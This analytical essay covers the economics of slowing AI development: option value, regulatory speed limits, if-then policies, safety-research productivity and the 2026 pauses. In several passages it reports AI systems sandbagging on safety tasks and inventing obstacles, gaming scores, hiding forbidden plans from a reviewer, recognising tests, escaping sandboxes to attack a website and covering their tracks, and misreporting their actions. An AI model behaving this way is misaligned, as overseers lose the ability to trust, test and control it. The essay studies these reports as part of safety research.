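The world can withhold superintelligence now and still build it later, but the reverse may be impossible. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why this kind of difference should affect a decision. Arrow and Fisher considered a piece of wild land. If people leave it alone they can still develop it later, but if they develop it they can't get the wilderness back. Leaving it alone therefore has an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, in addition to the value of the wilderness itself.

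Suppose a company could deploy an AI system that is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and that is worth 100 to society if safe and −300 if harmful.

| Choice | If safe | If harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 | −300 | −100 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait at a cost of 10 and learn the truth | 90 | −10 | 40 |
| Wait at a cost of 10 and learn nothing | −10 | −10 | −10 |
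| Run a reversible trial that reveals the truth | 100 | −30 | 35 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the company learns something and acts on it. If it learns the truth, it deploys a safe system and drops a harmful one. If it learns nothing, the system's expected value is still −100, so the company doesn't deploy it and has lost 10 by waiting.

Option value can matter even when deploying now looks worthwhile. If the chance of harm were 20%, deploying now would be worth 20, but waiting to learn whether deployment would cause harm would be worth 70. A company that had to decide today should deploy if the chance of harm is below 25%, but one that could wait and find out should deploy at once only if the chance is below about 3%.

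Imperfect research is useful only if it is good enough to change the decision. Suppose the chance of harm is again 50%, and research would expose a harmful system half the time and never flag a safe one as harmful. If it finds nothing, the chance of harm falls to 33%, which is still above the 25% threshold for deployment, so the company won't deploy either way. To be worth its cost, the research has to expose harmful systems at least 73% of the time. At 90%, waiting is worth 25, which is less than the trial is worth.

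The trial's value, however, depends on being able to stop it. If there were more than about a 26% chance that a harmful system couldn't be withdrawn, the trial would be worse than never deploying. Delay can also do irreversible damage, because people may die waiting for a cure and a country may not regain a lost lead. In the example, the loss of 10 from waiting stands for all such damage. If that loss were above 50, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile even if it revealed the whole truth.

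### Where the information comes from

Economists who have modelled the regulation of AI disagree about whether to slow down mainly because they make different assumptions about learning.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a technology's dangers over time. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. If the damage would be large and would grow in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively favoured a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

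Joshua Gans, another economist, thinks this conclusion depends on assuming that people can learn about harm without using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use the technology. His model has two periods. In the first, society adopts AI on some scale $x$ between 0 and 1. If AI is harmful, society finds out with probability $x$, so wider use makes discovery more likely. If no harm appears, society uses Bayes' rule to lower its initial credence $\mu$ that AI is harmful, and lowers it more if $x$ was larger.

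Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 100 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 400, so that a harmful AI again has a net value of −300. Without any learning, society should adopt AI only if $\mu$ is below 25%. If it can learn by using AI and can abandon it afterwards, adopting it fully is worthwhile up to about 40%, counting both periods equally. At a credence of one third, for instance, society expects to lose 33 in the first period but to gain 67 in the second, because by then it will have dropped AI if it proved harmful. In general, if $b$ is the benefit, $d$ the damage and $\delta$ the weight given to the second period, full adoption is worthwhile when

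$$\mu \le \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}.$$

(Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the same draft give a plus.)

If society can't abandon AI once it has adopted it, learning by doing moves both optimists and pessimists towards partial adoption. With the same numbers, someone who puts the chance of harm at 20% would adopt AI fully if there were nothing to learn, but should start at about two-thirds of full scale. Someone at 27% would otherwise reject it, but should try it at a little under half of full scale. The table shows how learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period.

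| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for moderate pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Gans is mostly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and treats extinction as a separate worry about more advanced systems. For those harms, learning by doing is a reasonable assumption. He points out that a laboratory study may show what a social media algorithm does to people in the short term but miss its effects once millions of people have changed their habits. The assumption is much less attractive for a catastrophe, since people are trying to avoid ever observing one. Small-scale use also can't reveal a danger that appears only at full scale or only in a more capable system.

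Whether adoption is reversible depends partly on how a company releases a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. But it can't recall the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, once it has published them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). So someone who finds Gans convincing could support rapid deployment of models that companies can switch off, yet oppose publishing the weights of the most capable ones.

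### Limits that move with the evidence

A regulator usually knows less than the company it regulates, and the company may care less than the regulator about harm to other people. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo have studied what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it cares about that harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, warn about what they call weak optimism. Suppose a company gains 100 if its system is safe but bears only 100 of the 300 lost if the system is harmful. The company will deploy if it thinks the chance of harm is below 50%, while the public would want it to deploy only below 25%. If the chance is 55%, the company holds back. It then runs a test that would expose a harmful system a third of the time, and the test finds nothing. The chance of harm drops to 45% and the company deploys,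 with an expected loss to the public of 80. Without the test it would not have deployed, so a little learning can be worse than none. Koh and Sanguanmoo think weak optimism arises naturally when harms are rare and extreme, since every period without a disaster makes a company slightly more confident.

They recommend an adaptive sandbox, in which a company may develop its technology freely up to a firm limit that the regulator raises or lowers as it learns more. Below the limit, the company can act on everything it knows. If it cares less than the public about harm, any news bad enough to make it stop would also make the public want it to stop. At the limit, it has to stop however optimistic it is. They show that, within their model, this gives the regulator the best guaranteed result however the company learns and whatever its preferences.

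In the first model, people learn only by developing the technology further. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) lets them learn from the passage of time as well. Going further might reveal a side effect, but some side effects take years to appear at any scale. The best policy in this model is a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. The paper also proves that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy among those with the best guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to revise later. A regulator with another policy might be tempted to soften it after a company stalled, and a company that expected this would stall on purpose.

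This is the strongest theoretical support for pacing in the economic literature described here, but it doesn't settle where the cap should be. The worst case in these models is the worst combination of what the company knows and what it wants, so the regulator still needs its own probability that the technology is harmful, and its own estimate of the gains and losses, to calculate the cap. Two regulators who accept the theorem could set very different caps, one close to zero and the other too high to slow anyone down. The model also assumes a single company that can't evade the cap, so it leaves out the careless foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo say it is still an open question where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

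They also don't think their result vindicates past calls to stop. In hindsight, they judge the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason is good, but the first relies on a clean record, and their own account of weak optimism explains why a clean record can make people too confident.

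### Testing instead of choosing a date

In another version of Bostrom's timing model, test results decide when to launch. When an advanced system first exists, nobody knows how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if launched. The probability could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and Bostrom treats all seven as equally likely, so the average is 50%. Safety work then lowers the risk, and developers run a test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time.

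If we ignore the safety work, one pass lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and a second lowers it to about 12%. A fail on the first test instead raises it to about 80%. Tests like these are good at exposing very dangerous systems, since a system with an 80% risk would pass three times in a row less than 1% of the time. They are poor at telling a moderately dangerous system from a fairly safe one. A system with a 20% risk of killing everyone is not safe, but it would pass three times in a row about half the time.

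The best plan is therefore to launch if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly. Under Bostrom's assumptions, this usually leads to a launch within a year or two unless the system was very risky at the start. Testing improves the expected outcome by allowing an earlier launch or lowering the risk at launch. The improvement is small, partly, Bostrom says, because he assumed that tests are rare and insensitive.

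Two of Bostrom's inputs are questionable. He again uses the principle of indifference to treat the seven values as equally likely, and a list with more low values would have given a starting average well below 50%. More importantly, he assumes that a dangerous system shows its danger in tests as often as its risk implies. Suppose that a system recognises half of all tests and always behaves well in those. A single pass then lowers the average risk only from 50% to about 40%, compared with 20% under Bostrom's assumption. This worry is realistic, because Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Improving the tests would therefore help more than running more bad ones.

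### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar but less clear-cut choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm from AI.

The technology scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem in 1980 as the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people could still change it easily but don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He concluded that people should prefer technologies and policies that are cheap to correct. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where early choices of reactor followed military needs and locked the industry into designs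 that might not have been the safest. He worries that AI companies are likewise concentrating on a few designs, and that there may be no alternative ready when harm appears. He proposes funding research on other designs now so that alternatives are available, though most of them will probably never be needed.

Evidence since 2025 partly supports both sides. Some harms appear only when a system is in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a government relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

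Going ahead has also produced evidence of danger. In February 2026 Bengio, who chairs the report, told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that newer models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. A pause a year earlier would probably have delayed some of that evidence. But Bengio also said that AI is advancing much faster than people's ability to manage the risks. Knowing that a system deceives people isn't enough to stop it, so going ahead quickly can increase knowledge of the danger and still leave society less safe.

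### If-then policies

An if-then policy is a commitment to take a particular action if a particular thing happens. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar blueprint in 2024. For example, a developer might commit to strengthening its security and monitoring how people use a model if tests show that the model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of them built around commitments like this. The frameworks differed in what would happen if a threshold was crossed. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's framework called for halting development at the highest level of risk until certain safeguards were in place, while Microsoft's called for further review and safeguards. Anthropic's had not yet defined any level above its third.

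A threshold has to leave time for the response. Suppose a company needs a year to build the safeguards. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will more than triple during that year, so the company has to start when the system can handle tasks less than a third as long as the dangerous ones. If automated research halved the doubling time, the company would have to start when the system could handle tasks less than a tenth as long. Faster progress therefore means people must act earlier and with weaker evidence.

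IFP wants governments to prepare before any threshold is crossed. It reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, and that a simple forecast by METR has more than 99% of research tasks automated by 2032. It also fears that unprepared politicians would respond to an alarming event with crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. In August 2026 it proposed five criteria for measures to take now:

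1. They should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. They should not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

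The third criterion is the most useful when risk data is missing, because a measure that meets it can be justified without an agreed probability of danger. Defences against engineered viruses would also help in a natural pandemic, and better cybersecurity is useful whoever the attacker is. IFP also recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works on AI testing, at least $84 million a year, and developing technology to check what other countries are doing with their AI chips. The checking technology has option value because, without a way to verify a slowdown, countries may be unable to slow down together even if they all want to. Having the technology doesn't oblige them to slow down.

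Not all of IFP's 23 recommendations meet the criterion so easily. IFP also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to lengthen the American lead and allow more time to manage the risks. Those controls cost American firms sales and could make China less willing to cooperate on the verification that IFP also recommends. Whether they would be worthwhile if AI proves safe depends on one's view of the rivalry with China, and people disagree about that as much as they do about AI. The criteria are also designed to favour preparation over restriction, so someone who believes that the danger is close and severe could accept all five and still think the resulting measures too weak.

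### When the alarm fails

Like any flexible plan, an if-then policy fails if nobody notices the danger or nobody acts on it. If tests would expose a harmful system 70% of the time, and the developer or the government would then have a 60% chance of stopping it, the policy would stop 42% of harmful systems. In the example at the start of this section, with even odds, deploying under this policy would have an expected value of −37, which is better than deploying with no test but worse than never deploying. To beat never deploying, the policy would have to stop more than two-thirds of harmful systems. Even if a test caught 90% of them, somebody would have to act on the result about 74% of the time.

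There are reasons to doubt both parts. Bengio and colleagues write that models can perform worse in tests than elsewhere and that evidence on how well companies' safety practices work is limited. The thresholds a few governments have set also count only the computing power used to train a model, but developers can now make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers.

Acting on a bad result is expensive for a company with competitors. Bengio and colleagues know of no established way for outsiders to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Bostrom warns that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

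The record so far is mixed. In 2025 several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. They could have described the same results as "no evidence" of danger, but the cautious interpretation was easier to accept because it let them keep selling the models. A rule that halted development whenever nobody could rule out a loss of control would for now amount to a ban, and the companies it would stop also interpret most of the tests.

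## What would show whether extra time makes AI safer?

Slowing AI down makes it safer only if researchers use the extra time to make later systems less dangerous. Nobody has measured safety productivity, which is how much they achieve in a month. Bostrom's timing model uses a range of assumed values, from no progress to a 99% fall in risk each year. A newer model addresses how high safety productivity must be before a government can keep its promises about AI.

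### How productive must safety research be?

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies the period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. A regulator wants to promise both a risk ceiling, which caps the chance of catastrophe in any one month, and a development deadline, which caps how far any milestone may be delayed compared with full-speed development. The deadline represents the lead over a rival country. A stricter ceiling requires more safety research, which takes more time, but the deadline limits how much time is available.

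In the model, the monthly danger is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the company's best system, $\dot F$ is how fast it is growing, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. The terms in brackets are state risk and step risk. The factor $e^{-S}$ reduces both, halving them each time $S$ grows by about 0.69.

In Gan's worked example, the whole period takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30. The ceiling is about 4.8% a month for three leading companies together. If nobody had done any safety research, merely running the final system would cause a catastrophe within about 11 days on average. That danger is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it nearly six times. With all the computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and complying takes at least 17.2 months. If $a$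 is safety productivity as a fraction of the value in the example, the minimum is $17.2/a$ months, which fits into 30 months only if

$$a \ge \frac{17.2}{30} \approx 0.57.$$

If productivity is below 0.57, no policy can keep both promises. Above that, success still isn't guaranteed, because building the system takes some of the computing power. Gan found one plan that works when productivity is at least 0.69. The company does only safety research for a year, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. Customers get nothing until the 30 months are over. At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed in the example. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

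The ceiling by itself does little to reduce the total risk. If the danger stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's plan has a risk of only 8% because it stays far below the ceiling until the last few months.

These figures depend on a judgement that extra time helps. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* supposed, "for the sake of example", that AI would irreversibly take over with 75% probability in a full-speed transition, and with about 40% probability if outside assessors capped each company's risk. The group added that it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a year's pause with ordinary safety research, and calculates that each month of research would then have to cut all later danger by 8.3%. If the group had written 60% instead of 40%,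 the same equations with the same ceiling would require about 31.5 months of pure safety work, and the two promises would be incompatible. Gan acknowledges that the inputs are judgements, not estimates.

Most forecasters put the risk far below 75%. Gan reran the example with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the required productivity didn't change because Gan lowered the ceiling in proportion. Someone who thinks the danger is small and keeps the original ceiling would need much less from safety research.

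The model is more informative about the case where safety research achieves nothing. Slowing down can then make catastrophe more likely, because state risk keeps building up without any gain in safety. In the example, holding capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making companies do their research with 21-month-old models would raise it by 16.8 points. To justify slowing AI down, supporters of pacing therefore need evidence that AI is dangerous, that safety research works, and that what researchers learn from today's systems still protects people from stronger ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value as systems became stronger, Gan's plan would need safety research to be more productive than the example assumes.

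### Can AI do the safety research?

AI systems might make safety research more productive by doing much of it themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Five AI agents worked in parallel on each behaviour. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

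A further benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement was real. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did. The agents' score is also inflated because it was the best of about 150 noisy ones (the optimizer's curse). Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They point out that an agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so agents can try far more ideas, which people can then refine.

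The effect of extra time on catastrophic risk depends on how much of that risk comes from failures that already have tests. If those failures account for a tenth of it, eliminating all of them would cut the risk by 10%, little more than the expected reduction from a single month of research in Gan's example. The rest might come from behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and without a benchmark the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only when a system works on a task for days. Experiments on those failures would take much longer, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

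In a smaller study, an AI model worked on a slightly more capable one, which is closer to what companies would have to do with advanced AI. In about 60 hours, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best one scored 65% in an audit that covered only the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training.

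Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. A few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that the paper reports, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

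### Who chooses what to work on?

Even if agents can improve scores quickly, someone still has to decide which problems they should work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals for which experienced researchers had a clear preference, and asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each pair. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time, while random guessing would agree 50% of the time. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model did little better than guessing.

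The benchmark measures agreement with experts, though, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. The experts' estimated agreement with one another was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised it to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a wide gap in scores raised it to 77%. If experienced researchers often can't agree on which safety project is better, some of the extra time from a slowdown will go into poor projects, whoever chooses them.

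AI models seem to have a similar weakness outside safety. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields. Expert reviewers compared AI proposals with papers that people published later, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals' ratings trailed most on likelihood of success.

AI's poor judgement limits how much it can speed up safety research. Suppose that only people can choose problems and interpret results, and that this makes up a fifth of the work. Even if AI does everything else instantly, research can go at most five times as fast.

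### When the AI researcher holds back

Safety research could also become less productive as models become more capable. On 4 November OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI then gave it pairs of coding tasks that were technically the same but described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. As thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

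*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the paired tasks used the same code with different names, comments and documentation. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI couldn't establish the cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. When OpenAI removed every case in which Astra's written reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. OpenAI found no sign that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, and the simplest explanation is that it was too cautious about work that looked harmful, such as training a model to evade monitoring.

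This is much better evidence about safety productivity than about catastrophe. A cautious model can mislead its developers without plotting against them. One researcher made no progress for several days on a project to measure sabotage, then moved quickly after switching to another model. A team without a second model to try might have concluded that the method didn't work. If all safety research lost as much as the drop from 16% to 10%, which is more than a third, the productivity in Gan's example would fall to about 0.63, and the plan to spend a year on safety first would no longer work. But nobody knows whether a few coding tasks are typical of safety research as a whole.

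### Was 2023 too early, and is a year too short?

Amodei argues that the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight" and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

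Gan's model gives some support to delaying a pause until there are better AI models to study. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learn loses its value along the way, the best time to start a one-year pause is about nine months in. That pause cuts the risk from 75% to 27%, while a pause at the very start cuts it to 30%, so waiting gains only three percentage points in this example. If early knowledge keeps its value, pausing immediately is best even when productivity triples.

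The automated researchers' work suggests that some early knowledge lasts. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed built on an approach from a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used a family of training methods whose main version also dates from 2023. This is evidence that people could have learned something useful in 2023, but the agents were treating familiar failures in small models, so it doesn't show that work from 2023 would help control a superintelligence. A pause in 2023 could also have given governments more time to set up institutions, which doesn't require advanced models.

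Another problem with Amodei's argument is that people can repeat it at any date. By 2028, today's models may also look as primitive as bacteria. To avoid this, the argument's defenders should say in advance which abilities make a model worth studying. Amodei does name some, including acting as an agent, deception, cheating and cyberattacks, and current models have them.

The AI Futures Project thinks a year or two would be far too short. Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, doesn't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing part of the research.

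Part of this disagreement could be about effort. At the productivity assumed in Gan's example, a pause at the start would take nearly four years to bring the total risk down to 5% if companies kept safety research at its usual 5% of computing power. If they devoted all their computing power to it, the pause would take about 15 months. But these figures hold only if every month cuts the danger by the same proportion. Lifland's group may be right that some essential idea is missing, in which case nobody can say how long it will take to find. The record so far can't settle this. It would help if both sides named in advance the alignment problems they expect a year of concentrated work to solve.

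### How fast is the fast path?

How much a month of delay is worth also depends on how much capability a company would otherwise add in that month. Anthropic has drawn a line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and has planned stronger security and monitoring for when it gets there. In an August risk report, the company said it didn't believe it had reached the line. It invited METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to check. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff, and concluded that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

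METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for more kinds of error. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR warned this figure is uncertain. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, but METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

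METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its line, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the reply, in which McCandlish also promises the company's own analysis.

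Some of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Anthropic's statement dates from August and METR's estimate from October, and a system card Anthropic published in between put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR also saw scores for three internal models that are better than any the public has used. thezvi writes that, from public models alone, one could argue that the trend hadn't changed apart from a single jump. That may help explain why, in August, Epoch AI had seen no recent speed-up. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence about the causes from the published report, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

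Staff impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. Employees with access to the best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. This gap is a reason to distrust similar impressions about safety work.

If capability grows 1.9 times as fast, safety research has to achieve 1.9 times as much per month to keep up. Anthropic has an index of its models' capability, but as Gan notes, nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger. METR's finding therefore raises the value of slowing down only for someone who already believes that safety research isn't accelerating as much as capability is.

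### What the pauses of 2026 can tell us

Companies developing AI at full speed have already lost control of some agents. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a secure test, attacked Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. The July incident is evidence about the risk at full speed, but it doesn't show how often such incidents would happen at a slower pace, because nobody was developing comparable systems slowly at the same time.

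The incident led to something like an experiment. OpenAI's *path to astra* says the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. On 20 September, another OpenAI model reached the internet from a training environment that was meant to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most powerful models again. It also dropped a planned release after safety tests found, among other problems, that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and misreported what it had done.

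It isn't safe to conclude from the second escape that the first pause failed, or from the quick alarm that it worked. The models had changed, and better monitoring can detect more incidents even if fewer happen. Companies also tend to pause after something has gone badly wrong, and the period after an unusually bad event is likely to be quieter whether or not they pause. Judging the pause's effect requires knowing how many incidents would have happened without it.

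Anthropic's pause was different because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company planned to spend the time mainly on protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment.

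A reader of that post asked whether this was simply a normal gap between training runs. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the same doubt, arguing that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did move something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

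Even if the delay was exactly as Amodei describes, it would be hard to learn from. Lifland's group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Another reader of the post points out that Anthropic is also moving researchers from capability work to safety work. If its next model turns out safer, nobody could tell whether the extra time or the extra staff was the reason.

### A better experiment

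Nobody can run two copies of the world, but a company can run two or more copies of a model. A useful trial could work like this:

1. Before it starts, the company and outside assessors publish what they will count, such as how often a model does something its instructions forbid, how often it hides this, and how long staff take to stop it.
2. The company makes several copies of a partly trained model and draws lots. Half the copies continue on the normal schedule. The others get six weeks of extra safety work first, then the same capability training.
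3. The assessors test all the copies without knowing which ones had the extra time, using tests that the company has never seen.
4. Some copies get two weeks of extra time and others twelve, to show whether the first few weeks do most of the good.
5. Researchers apply what they learned to the next, more capable generation, and the assessors test that too.

Parts of this already exist on a small scale. Chen and colleagues had their agents fully describe each method before it was trained, then froze the descriptions so that nobody could change them to fit the results. Their hidden benchmark serves as the unseen tests. Copying a leading model several times would be expensive, so a first trial might use smaller models, which would make the fifth step even more important.

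The pauses of 2026 could hardly have shown whether extra time makes AI safer. At the rate in Gan's example, six weeks of ordinary safety work should remove about 11% of the danger. If models on the normal schedule do something forbidden in 2% of test tasks, models given the extra weeks would do so in about 1.8%. Assessors would need nearly 60,000 tasks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. If the extra weeks halved the rate of forbidden actions to 1%, about 2,300 tasks per group would be enough. AI agents can complete that many tasks, but running thousands of tasks on one copy doesn't replace testing several separately trained copies, because training runs can differ by chance.

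Extra safety training might teach a model to behave well only when it suspects a test, which would make the copies given more time look safer than they are. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. So the assessors should also check records of ordinary work inside the company, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

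Outside evaluators would need full access for such a trial. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that companies are giving recently admitted evaluators the employee-like access they promised. METR's experience with redactions suggests that the evaluators and the company should agree before the trial that the company can't remove the chosen measures from the published results, even if it may keep its training methods secret.

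Governments could also compare companies. Suppose one company slows down for three months and its serious incidents fall from 10 to 6 per million tasks, while a company that carried on falls from 10 to 8 over the same months. The slowdown then accounts for at most 2 of the 4-point reduction, because the rest of the reduction would probably have happened anyway. Drawing lots for who slows down first would prevent companies from choosing a time that suited them. Competitors would have to cooperate, and Amodei notes that some forms of cooperation are legally difficult without government support. With only a handful of companies, the result would be much less certain than one from comparing copies of a model.

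A trial with copies would produce a measured relative risk for each failure the assessors tested for. To estimate the relative risk of catastrophe, people would still have to judge how often such failures lead to disaster, and allow for dangers the assessors never thought to test for. The result could still change minds if people commit to their predictions beforehand. Someone who accepts Gan's example should expect a fall of about 11% after six weeks, and someone who thinks safety research is useless should expect none. Lifland could accept a large fall and still want many more years, because he worries about whether the methods will work on a superintelligence, and the trial would not include one.

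## What would show what delay costs?

Even a perfect trial of extra safety time would not measure what people lose by waiting. A rival could take the lead, patients could die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and some other disaster could come first. A pause could also end in a sudden jump in capability, and the world would miss some economic growth. Researchers have measured parts of these harms better than they have measured the danger of AI, but the most important figure is usually still a guess.

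### How large is the lead?

If one developer withholds a system, others can still build it. The downside of an American slowdown therefore depends partly on how far behind Chinese companies are.

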